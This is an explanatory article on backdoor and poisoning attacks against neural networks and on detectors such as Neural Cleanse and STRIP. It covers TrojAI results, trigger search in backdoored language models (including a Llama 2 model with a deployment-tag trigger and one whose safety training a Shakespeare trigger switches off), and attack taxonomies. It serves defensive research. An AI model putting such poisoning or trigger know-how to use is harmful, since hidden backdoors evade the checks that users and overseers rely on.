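Suppose a small sticker makes a network label every traffic sign "speed limit". The smallest pattern that can do this is at most as large as the sticker. To make the network give every image a label without a backdoor, a pattern has to outweigh the content of each image, so it usually has to cover much more of the image. The target label should therefore stand out because an unusually small pattern is enough to reach it.

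The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled images, but no images with the trigger. For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_x L\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,\; t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i .$$

The mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it), and $\Delta$ holds the replacement colours. The first sum is the loss for label $t$ over all the images. The second is the size of the pattern, which equals the number of replaced pixels if the mask contains only zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The search resembles a label-targeted attack on a single image, except that one pattern has to work on all the images.

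The last step compares the pattern sizes. Suppose a classifier with ten labels gives sizes of 100, 105, 95, 110, 90, 102, 98, 104, 96 and 20. Their median is 99. The distances from the median are 1, 6, 4, 11, 9, 3, 1, 5, 3 and 79, and the median of these distances, the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 6.67, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number:

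$$\frac{|20 - 99|}{1.4826 \times 4.5} \approx 11.8.$$

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median. The last label's index is far above 2, while the label with the next smallest pattern, of size 90, has an index of only 1.3. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would separate the two labels less clearly. The last label's small pattern would lower the mean to 92 and raise the standard deviation to 24.6, so it would be only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

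Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for clean versions of them. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 labels would fall below the threshold by chance. Chance probably does not fully explain the false alarms, though, because the method flagged no labels in the clean version of the same recogniser.

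The recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's trigger. For the digits, it was in the same corner as the trigger but covered 12 pixels instead of 16. In a face recogniser with a different kind of backdoor, it was in another part of the image and less than a tenth of the trigger's size, yet it still produced the target label. A network can therefore learn to respond to patterns that the attacker never used.

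A rough copy of the trigger is still enough to remove many backdoors. Wang and colleagues added the recovered pattern to a fifth of a small training set, left the labels correct, and trained each model on it for one pass. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger worked on the four models with *BadNets* backdoors:

| Model | Before | After training on clean images only | After training with the recovered pattern |
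|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 95.7% | 0.1% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 95.1% | 6.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 93.3% | 6.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Ordinary training on clean images barely affected the backdoors, so the improvement came from finding the trigger.

Neural Cleanse depends on a target label in two ways. For each label, it searches for a pattern that sends all images to that label, and it then judges whether the pattern's size is normal by comparing it with the sizes for the other labels. If triggered images spread evenly over nine wrong labels, the attacker's trigger sends only about a ninth of them to any one label, far short of the 99% that the search requires. The defender could instead search for the smallest pattern that causes any mistake, but that would give only one size for the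 whole model, which the defender would have to compare with sizes from other models known to be clean.

The comparison also becomes unreliable when many labels have their own triggers, because small patterns are then no longer unusual. Wang and colleagues could still recover the triggers, and training a traffic-sign model with the patterns for all its labels cut the attacks' average success rate to 2.8%. For backdoors that work only on some classes, they proposed searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which succeeded in a test with one pair of digits. This search might also reveal the next-class rule, under which each class has its own fixed wrong label, but it would not help with an even spread.

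### STRIP: an answer that does not change

STRIP blends each incoming image with many others, for example 100 pictures chosen at random from a clean set. If it blends a photograph of a truck with pictures of dogs, ships and other objects, the network's predictions are usually uncertain or vary between blends. If the photograph contains a trigger with a single target label, the trigger remains visible in the blends, and the network keeps predicting that label with high confidence.

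To measure uncertainty, Gao and colleagues calculate the entropy of the probabilities for each of the $N$ copies and take the average:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)} \log_2 p_i^{(n)}.$$

STRIP flags an image if its score, in bits, is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using clean images, so that only a small share of them, such as 1%, are flagged.

If the network gives every copy the same label with probability 1, the score is 0 bits. If it gives all ten labels equal probability, the score is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. If a backdoor makes it give the correct label zero probability and the nine wrong labels equal probability, the score is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. Compared with complete uncertainty, a single-target trigger lowers the score by 3.32 bits, but a trigger with no target label lowers it by only 0.15 bits in this example, which leaves the detector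 little signal.

Clean images score lower in practice than in this example. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, they averaged 0.97 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was 0.28. A triggered image scoring 3.17 bits would be far above the clean ones, but STRIP flags only low scores. A defender who also checked for unusually high scores might notice it. Gao and colleagues suggested something similar after testing an attack designed to defeat STRIP, because the attack made clean images score more than 3 bits, which they considered a warning sign in itself.

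STRIP could also flag an untargeted backdoor if the network's predictions are confident, because it averages the uncertainty of the separate predictions instead of counting how many different labels appear. A network that gave each perturbed copy of an input a different label, each with a probability of 1, would still score 0 bits, and low scores set off the detector.

STRIP worked very well against single-target backdoors. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, it missed 1.85% of triggered images in one of five tests and none in the other four, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It also worked on a CIFAR-10 network with ten triggers, each with its own target label, missing at most 0.1% of the triggered images for any label. Many target labels are a problem for Neural Cleanse because it compares labels with one another. STRIP avoids this problem because it only needs the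 network to give a constant answer for the trigger in the image being tested.

The next-class rule has the opposite effect, although it is targeted. Blending a triggered 8 with other digits can change which digit the network recognises, and therefore its answer. Gao and colleagues say STRIP is not meant to detect backdoors that depend on the original class. Both detectors look for a label that stays the same across images, whether or not the attacker chose it.

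### The tests with CUBA

*CUBA* reports that both detectors failed against its backdoor, which spreads triggered images over several wrong labels and almost always causes a mistake. In the STRIP tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the scores of triggered images overlapped with those of clean images or were higher. Wu and Zhang attribute this to the lack of a target label, which is consistent with the calculation above.

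Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below 2 on all three datasets they tried. They attribute this to the form of the trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image that a second network generates for each input. Earlier work supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, found that it became less effective as triggers grew larger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* points out that methods of this kind assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, and that they fail on triggers such as a change in an image's style.

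The missing target label should also prevent Neural Cleanse from working, for the reasons given earlier, but the experiment can't separate this cause from the form of the trigger. That would require testing Neural Cleanse on a backdoor with the same kind of trigger but a single target label. If it missed that backdoor too, the form of the trigger would be enough to explain the failure.

Wu and Zhang also tried to remove their backdoor by switching off neurons that are inactive on clean images. With half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer switched off, 64.1% of triggered images still got a wrong label, and clean accuracy fell to 76.7%. With 90% switched off, the reported success rate was 17.5% and clean accuracy was 25.3%. The paper's definition of success is any wrong label, so the damaged network would have labelled 82.5% of triggered images correctly, more than three times the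 share for clean images. This is implausible, so the figures for heavy pruning are not reliable evidence of how well the backdoor survives.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of competitions that began in 2020. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams had to identify the backdoored ones. The models classified images and text, detected objects in images, played simple games and detected malware, and some later ones were large language models.

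Early detectors in this setting often still assumed a single target. Zhang and colleagues, for example, described untargeted backdoors in 2022 but assumed that each poisoned model had one target class. On TrojAI's public data, their detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, meaning it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 93% of the time.

Reese and colleagues distinguish two main strategies. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, works backwards from the model's behaviour to a trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights without running any inputs, so it doesn't need to guess a target label. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion took much more computing power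 but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as the models grew.

These results provide little evidence about triggers without a chosen label. In the image-classification rounds, a model could contain up to four triggers, but each had a fixed target class, so a weight-based detector that did well there had learned from models with fixed targets. The object-detection rounds moved further from the original idea of a target label. Some triggers made a model fail to detect an object, such as one zebra in a herd, and others shifted the box the model drew around an object.

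Detectors also raised false alarms when a model had faults that nobody had planted. A model may learn, for example, to associate cows with grass, and a search for triggers can find this shortcut. Reese and colleagues call these faults "natural" Trojans and note that an attacker could exploit them too, so finding them is still useful. But finding a small pattern that changes the label doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model.

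The report describes complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because traces may remain and the repair can damage normal performance. For large language models, it calls even traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The programme had less evidence about large language models, since only 194 of its models, about 1%, came from the rounds on them.

### Finding unknown triggers in text

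A search like Neural Cleanse's is harder in text, because words can't change gradually as pixels can. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a large language model propose changes to a text, and scores them by whether they push the backdoored classifier towards the target label. It then trains the classifier on texts that contain the recovered trigger and have correct labels. The defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

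The method first has to identify the target label. It selects the 5% of training examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most early in training, and takes the most common label among them. On average over three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the defence cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. The victim in these tests was BERT, a small model by the standards of 2026. The table shows how much the defence relied on the target label in a test on hate speech:

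| Trigger | No defence | Full method | Without identifying the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare word | 99.0% | 18.5% | 28.9% |
| A short sentence | 100.0% | 7.8% | 69.7% |
| A sentence structure | 98.3% | 29.1% | 57.4% |
| A biblical style | 85.5% | 11.3% | 95.4% |

Without the target label, the method did no better than no defence against the biblical-style trigger, though it recovered a rare-word trigger more easily. This 2026 method therefore still depends on the assumption behind Neural Cleanse, at least for triggers that involve more than one word.

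Other methods search for the trigger without knowing what it produces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a version of Llama 2 that repeats a hostile sentence when a prompt begins with a tag about deployment. The method's top-ranked phrases were about being deployed, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safety training, and the method found prompts about playing an archaic character. An investigator gets a strong hint about the trigger from such results, but still has to work out its exact wording and effect.

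A defender may not always need to match the trigger exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also make backdoored language models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. How close the match must be evidently varies between backdoors.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to extract poisoned examples a model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effect on the model's output and attention. The scanner's developers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It is designed mainly for fixed triggers and comes with no guarantee.

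The same paper describes a way to detect the bad behaviour itself, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With a ROC-AUC above 0.99, they predicted when the model was about to misbehave, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. This method needs neither a trigger nor a target label, but the tests used models that researchers had backdoored, and the classifiers may not work as well on other models.

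### Removing backdoors nobody has found

Removing one trigger does not necessarily remove others. When Wang and colleagues gave a traffic-sign network nine triggers for the same label, one round of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one, and it took three rounds to bring all nine below a 5% success rate. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that language models can behave differently when they are trained to ignore one known trigger and then tested on the others.

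They used six models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a set of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence giving the model's name as Bob or Alice. To remove a backdoor, they added its trigger to 1% of the texts in a clean training set, kept the normal continuations, and trained for 20 steps.

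In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed letter case. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress the other backdoors, so further training alone doesn't explain the effect. The backdoors with the narrowest targets, which output a fixed sentence, mostly survived the removal of other backdoors in all six models. In an image classifier, a single fixed answer makes a backdoor easier to detect.

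Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by what each removal changes inside the model. For each component $\ell$, they measure the average change $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ in its output on texts with a given trigger. They then compare two removals, $i$ and $j$, by adding up the differences:

$$\sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

A small total means that removing either backdoor changed the model in much the same places and by similar amounts. The smaller the total, the less often the untouched backdoor still worked, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. These correlations may overstate the link because they include measurements from every stage of training, and both quantities can fall as training continues. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor because calculating it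 requires that backdoor's trigger.

The proposed defence is to plant harmless backdoors in a model and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes any hidden ones. The closest test used the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted two language-switching backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added six more. In the larger model, removing the added backdoor for lower-case text also weakened the two original ones.

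However, all the triggers in these experiments had the same form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any group of three odd words in the middle of a text. The experiments don't show whether the defence would work against another kind of trigger, such as a topic or a style of writing.

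## Borderline attacks and other ways of classifying them

Rosenberg and colleagues describe feature-targeted attacks in two ways that don't cover the same attacks. In their taxonomy, an attack is feature-targeted if its malicious behaviour appears only on inputs "stamped with an attack trigger", however the model came to respond to the trigger. The taxonomy also lists the phase of an attack (training or use) separately from its targeting, which suggests that feature-targeted attacks could occur in either phase. Later in the survey, they describe the same category as "a special form of poisoning attack", which limits it to attacks that interfere with training.

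The two descriptions agree when the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign. They are harder to reconcile when the trigger works on an untampered model, when a tampered model needs no trigger, when the trigger occurs naturally, or when the tampering happens after deployment.

### Patterns that fool an honest model

Most adversarial examples suit only one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others instead looked for a single faint pattern $v$ that changes the label of most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), the pattern has to meet two conditions:

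$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_x\big(C(x+v) \neq C(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The pattern's size, measured by a chosen norm, must stay within the limit $\xi$, and the pattern may fail on at most a share $\delta$ of images. The search goes through a set of images one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the search finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and brings the total back within the limit. It repeats this until the pattern works on enough of the images.

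The researchers used 10,000 training images and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. These percentages include every changed label, even when the network went from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the correct one.

The attack was meant to be label-indiscriminate, but GoogLeNet gave most of the altered images one of a few "dominant" labels, which nobody had chosen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

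Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a pattern with a chosen label. Their patch $q$ replaces part of the picture, so it need not be faint. They searched for

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_t(A(q,x))\big],$$

where $A(q,x)$ is the image $x$ with the patch pasted in at a random position, size and angle. The average runs over many images, so the patch has to work whatever else is in the picture. In a test with a printed patch, the network VGG-16 first labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

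The patch closely fits the wording of the survey's definition, since somebody stamps it on an input and the same group of pixel values works on many images. The faint pattern fits less closely, because the altered images share a change in pixel values rather than the values themselves. Neither fits the description of backdoors as poisoning, since nobody interfered with training. *BadNets* also excludes both, because its definition compares the attacked model with an honestly trained one, and here they are the same model.

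A defender can remove a backdoor by replacing the network with one trained without tampering, but a universal pattern may still work on the replacement. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed the labels of at least 53.6% of photographs on each of five other networks. The yellow square in *BadNets*, by contrast, lowered an untampered network's accuracy by only 8 points.

One can also doubt whether the patch triggers hidden behaviour at all. A classifier has to give one label to a scene with several objects, and Brown and colleagues believe that their patch determines the label because it is more salient to the network than any real object. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) suggests that the attack works partly by adding an object that the network classifies as a toaster, even if people don't. On this view, the network is recognising objects in its usual way, and the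 patch is a very effective fake toaster. A picture of a real toaster, which Brown and colleagues used as a control, was much less effective than the patch.

Even without a backdoor, an attacker can choose which class of inputs a model gets wrong and which label it gives them. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) computed patterns that make a model mistake one class for another, such as airships for school buses. Their search raises the probability of the target label on the source class and of the correct label on other classes. The second part helps limit the attack to the source class, much as Tang and colleagues used cover images to confine a backdoor to one class. Over ten pairs of classes, the patterns made VGG-16 give the chosen label to 80.6% of images from the source class, but also to 29.9% of images from other classes. With faces, the rates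 were 81.6% and 1.9%.

The survey's claim that nobody had applied feature-targeted attacks in security also depends on which description of these attacks one uses. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an attack on Cylance's malware detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe as a universal evasion attack. Under the wording of the definition, it could count as an earlier feature-targeted attack, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't treat it as an exception, so they probably had poisoned models in mind.

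### One chosen image and no trigger

An attacker sometimes can't alter the input they want misclassified. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit the email or add a trigger to it, but may be able to influence the filter's training data.

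Their method poisons training images so that the trained network mislabels one unaltered image. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a fish, $x_t$, to get the label "dog". The attacker starts from a photograph of a dog, $x_b$, and searches for a poisoned image

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the values in the network's second-to-last layer. The first term makes the network represent the poisoned image much like the fish. The second keeps the poisoned image's pixels close to those of the dog, so that a person still labels it "dog". When the victim trains the final layer with this image and its correct label, the boundary between the classes moves to put the image on the dog side, along with the fish, whose representation is close to it.

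Shafahi and colleagues tried this 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and one poisoned image among 1,801 training images. The attack succeeded every time, while accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. It succeeded so consistently partly because the victim model trained only its final layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training images and could therefore fit them all exactly.

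When the victim retrained every layer, one poisoned image was not enough. Retraining changed the early layers, so the network represented the poisoned image as a dog again and no longer like the fish. With about 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. That experiment started from an already trained network, but *MetaPoison* (2020) later demonstrated clean-label poisoning of networks that the victim trained from scratch.

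As worded, the survey's definition doesn't count this attack as feature-targeted, because the attacker adds no trigger to the fish. The description of backdoors as a kind of poisoning doesn't settle the matter, since it doesn't imply that all poisoning is a backdoor. But even without a trigger, the poisoned dog achieves what Rosenberg and colleagues expected of backdoors, which is to get one chosen sample past a classifier without causing suspicious errors elsewhere.

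The attack doesn't strictly fit the survey's other two categories either. Both refer to a perturbed sample or an adversarial example, and the fish photograph is neither. "Label-targeted" is the natural description, since the attacker chooses which wrong label the model assigns, but it fits only if the term doesn't require the misclassified input to have been altered.

The formal definition in *BadNets* is broader. It requires only a predicate $P(x)$, which could equal 1 for the fish photograph and 0 for every other image. The poisoned network behaves almost normally when $P(x)=0$ and gives the attacker's label when $P(x)=1$. Counting a single photograph as a trigger stretches the term considerably, though, because the attacker has to poison a network again to target another photograph. With a sticker, the attacker can decide after training which signs to put it on.

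### A trigger that occurs naturally

Suppose an attacker finds photographs of cars with racing stripes in a training set and changes their labels to "bird". The trained network might then label other striped cars "bird" while recognising plain cars correctly. The attacker never needs to add stripes to an image, because the trigger is already present on some real cars.

The survey's definition is ambiguous about whether the stripes count as a trigger. The word "stamped" suggests that somebody adds the trigger, which would exclude them, but the same sentence also allows a trigger to be the existence of a specific feature in the input, which would include them. The later description of a trigger as any "secret, attacker-chosen property" covers the stripes, and the attacker has certainly poisoned the training data. The description of backdoors as poisoning is therefore the more inclusive of the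 two here, though it was the stricter one for the toaster patch.

The example also tests the claim by Vassilev and colleagues that only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. They separate these attacks from targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for a few chosen samples. The striped-car attack requires control of training labels but not of the images that the finished network receives, so the claim is too broad if this is a backdoor attack.

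Their glossary suggests excluding it by defining a backdoor pattern as a transformation or insertion applied to a sample. But they also list sunglasses and earrings as triggers that researchers have used in backdoors for face recognition. An attacker who puts on the sunglasses controls the test image, but a stranger wearing the same pair could set off the same backdoor without the attacker's help. Whether the attacker controls the test data therefore depends on how the backdoor is triggered, and the model may be identical in both cases. The claim holds for an artificial mark that appears only when the attacker adds it.

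If the striped-car attack doesn't count as a backdoor, it is subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker targets a group of inputs that share certain features. Vassilev and colleagues classify subpopulation poisoning as targeted poisoning, although it affects every member of the group and not just a few chosen samples. The same poisoned network could therefore be classified as a backdoor or as subpopulation poisoning, depending on whether one calls the stripes a trigger or the mark of a subpopulation.

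No measurement of the model would settle this question. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The detection method that Khaddaj and colleagues proposed therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

Natural triggers also change how one measures an attack. If the trigger is a sticker, an experimenter can compare the same photograph with and without it. If the trigger is stripes on a car, the experimenter needs photographs of real striped cars and has to compare the poisoned network's errors on them with those of an unpoisoned network. The user's own test set may also contain the trigger. If a test set of 10,000 images includes 1,000 cars and 1% of those have stripes, the backdoor can cause at most 10 extra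 errors, which would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The total would hardly change, but a user who looked through the errors might notice several striped cars.

### A trigger planted after deployment

Some models keep adjusting their weights after deployment to cope with conditions that the training data didn't cover, such as a new camera or bad weather. In test-time adaptation, the model learns from the unlabelled inputs it receives, for example by changing its weights so that its predictions become more confident. If several users share such a model, one user's inputs can affect another user's answers.

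*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that uses test-time adaptation to create triggered behaviour in a model that its owner trained honestly. The service collects a batch of images from different users, updates the model's weights on the whole batch, and then answers. The attacker submits slightly altered images, hoping they will share a batch with other users' images that carry the trigger. After the update, the images with the trigger should get the target label, and the rest should get roughly their usual answers.

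The attacker knows the model's original weights but not the adaptation method or anyone else's images. The attacker builds many practice batches from their own images and randomly assigns each image one of three roles. Some stand in for the victims' images and carry the trigger, some carry the changes the attacker is trying to improve, and the rest stay unaltered. One loss pushes predictions for the triggered images towards the target label, and another penalises changes in predictions for the unaltered images. The two losses conflicted in 99.9% of steps, so Nguyen and Nguyen gave priority to the first. The attack succeeded on about 90% of triggered inputs, while the overall pattern of predictions stayed close to normal.

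Earlier attacks on these systems moved a whole class to the target label, which can be easy to notice. With ten equally common labels, redirecting every image of one class doubles the target label's share of the answers from 10% to 20%. If an attack redirects only images that carry a trigger, and these make up 1% of images spread evenly over the classes, the share rises only to 10.9%. The operator has no correct labels to measure accuracy with, so label frequency is one of the few warning signs available.

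This attack fits the wording of the survey's definition well because it has a trigger and a chosen label, and the malicious behaviour is meant to appear only on inputs with the trigger. However, the trigger works only if the attacker's images are in the same batch. In the notation of *BadNets*, $P$ would have to depend on the whole batch and not just on $x$.

It is less clear whether this attack is poisoning. The attacker lacks the access to the training set that Rosenberg and colleagues require for poisoning, but the model still trains on the attacker's images. The survey's reasons for counting attacks on systems that keep learning as evasion don't apply here, because changing the weights is the purpose of the attacker's images, not a by-product, and the labels those images receive don't matter.

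Other researchers draw this line differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for an attack on detectors in industrial plants, which owners often retrain on data from normal operation. An attacker can imitate faulty sensor readings during retraining so that the detector later misses a real attack. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) also uses the term when a user gives an online malware detector false feedback on its answers. The attack by Nguyen and Nguyen fits both of the survey's descriptions if learning from a deployed system's inputs counts as training. If only the original training set counts, it fits the wording alone, as the toaster patch does.

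### Which inputs and which label

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by using the two scales from the first section. Attack specificity concerns the samples and ranges from "targeted" to "indiscriminate", while error specificity concerns the wrong label and is either "specific" or "generic". They introduced the second scale because a sample can be misclassified in more than one way when there are more than two labels.

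For poisoning, they express the difference as a choice of labels. The victim trains on clean and poisoned data together and obtains weights $\hat w$. The attacker then judges the result on a separate set of examples, $D_\text{val}$. In an error-generic attack, the attacker wants

$$\max \; L(D_\text{val}, \hat w),$$

the largest possible loss on the correct labels. In an error-specific attack, the attacker writes down the labels they would like to see, which gives a new set $D'_\text{val}$ with the same inputs, and wants

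$$\min \; L(D'_\text{val}, \hat w).$$

The attacker can specify which inputs the model should still get right by leaving their labels in $D'_\text{val}$ correct. In the fish example, the attacker would change only one photograph's label. To describe a backdoor, one could add copies of the images with the trigger inserted and give those copies the target label.

Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote that paper, use the same terms in their survey. Both papers warn in a footnote that earlier work had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the kind of error, although the established meaning of these words concerned the choice of samples. The warning had limited effect, and usage still differs between papers. Rosenberg and colleagues use "label-indiscriminate" for the error, while Shafahi and colleagues use "targeted" for the sample.

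The same attack can be "targeted" in one of these senses and "untargeted" in the other. If an attacker alters one particular photograph so that it gets any wrong label, the attack is "targeted" in Biggio and Roli's sense and "untargeted" in Carlini and Wagner's. The toaster patch is the opposite case, because it works on any scene but is designed to produce one label.

Vassilev and colleagues use both meanings in the same document. In their section on evasion, an attack is targeted if the attacker selects the class. In their section on poisoning, it is targeted if it affects a small number of selected samples. The table translates the main terms:

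| Meaning | Rosenberg and colleagues | Muñoz-González and colleagues; Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label will do | Label-indiscriminate | Error-generic | Untargeted (for evasion) |
| One chosen wrong label | Label-targeted | Error-specific | Targeted (for evasion) |
| Errors on selected samples | No general term | Targeted | Targeted poisoning (for attacks during training) |
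| Errors on any sample | No general term | Indiscriminate | Availability poisoning (for attacks during training) |
| Errors on samples with a planted trigger | Feature-targeted | No separate term on either scale | Backdoor poisoning |
| One pattern that works on many inputs to an honest model | No separate term | No separate term on either scale | Universal evasion |
| Attack on a finished model | Inference-phase attack | Exploratory, or evasion | Evasion |
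| Attack during training | Training-phase attack | Causative, or poisoning | Poisoning |

The two papers in the last row classify attacks by different criteria. Muñoz-González and colleagues call an attack causative if the attacker can influence both training and test data. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the data it requires. The poisoned-dog attack requires only training data, even if the attacker could also have altered test images.

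Vassilev and colleagues' glossary also defines a "functional attack" as one designed for a whole set of inputs instead of a single one. The term covers more than one category in the table, because they apply it both to universal perturbations and to backdoor triggers that spread over an image or vary with it. It describes how a pattern works, regardless of whether anyone tampered with the model.

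"Feature" is as ambiguous as "targeted". In "feature-targeted", a feature is a property of the input, such as a sticker. In the "feature space targeted attacks" of Gao and colleagues, features are the values inside a network, which the attacker makes resemble those of a picture from the target class. The poisoned dog also relies on a match between these internal values, so one could call it a feature-space attack even though it isn't feature-targeted. In "feature-vector" attacks on malware detectors, features are the numbers that a detector computes from a file.

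### One list or separate questions

A single list of three names is easy to use and covers the attacks that researchers study most. From the name "feature-targeted", a user can tell that testing on ordinary inputs may not reveal the problem. Rosenberg and colleagues included targeting in their taxonomy partly to show gaps in research on security software. A list suits this purpose because an empty category is easy to see, although in this case the category was no longer empty.

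Some attacks, such as a backdoor with one target label, belong to more than one category. If a paper describes such an attack only as "feature-targeted", readers don't know which label the attacker wanted, so they can't tell what the success rate measures. Attacks that make a model misclassify an unaltered image don't clearly fit any of the categories.

Separate questions handle these cases better. Two are the questions that Muñoz-González and colleagues ask, about samples and labels. A third, about when the attacker acts, is necessary to separate a backdoor from a patch:

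| Attack | When the attacker changes the model | Inputs that should fail | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Never | Any image with the pattern | Any |
| Toaster patch | Never | Any image with the patch | "Toaster" |
| Yellow square in *BadNets* | During training | Stop signs with the square | "Speed limit" |
| Poisoned dog image | During training | One fish photograph | "Dog" |
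| Relabelled striped cars | During training | Any striped car | "Bird" |
| Attack on test-time adaptation | After deployment | Images with the trigger that share a batch with the attacker's images | One chosen label |

All but the first would count as label-targeted if that term covered unaltered inputs. The second column shows why a defender who inspects the training data could find evidence of the striped-car attack but not of the toaster patch. The third column shows that the network with the poisoned dog has no trigger for a defender to find, although somebody tampered with the network.

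The extra detail makes the classification harder to use. A writer has to answer every question instead of choosing one name, and some answers add little, such as whether an attack on a single malicious file targets a particular label when the detector has only two. The original scale for samples is also too coarse for backdoors. It would call both the fish photograph and all images with a trigger "targeted", although the attacker has to choose the photograph before training and can add the trigger to new images at any time.

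Separate questions don't always have sharp answers either. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe attack specificity as a range, and the patterns of Akhtar and colleagues show why. The patterns were meant to affect one class, but on VGG-16 they also moved almost a third of the images from other classes to the target label. The word "targeted" describes the attacker's aim, and the share of other images affected shows how closely the result matched it.
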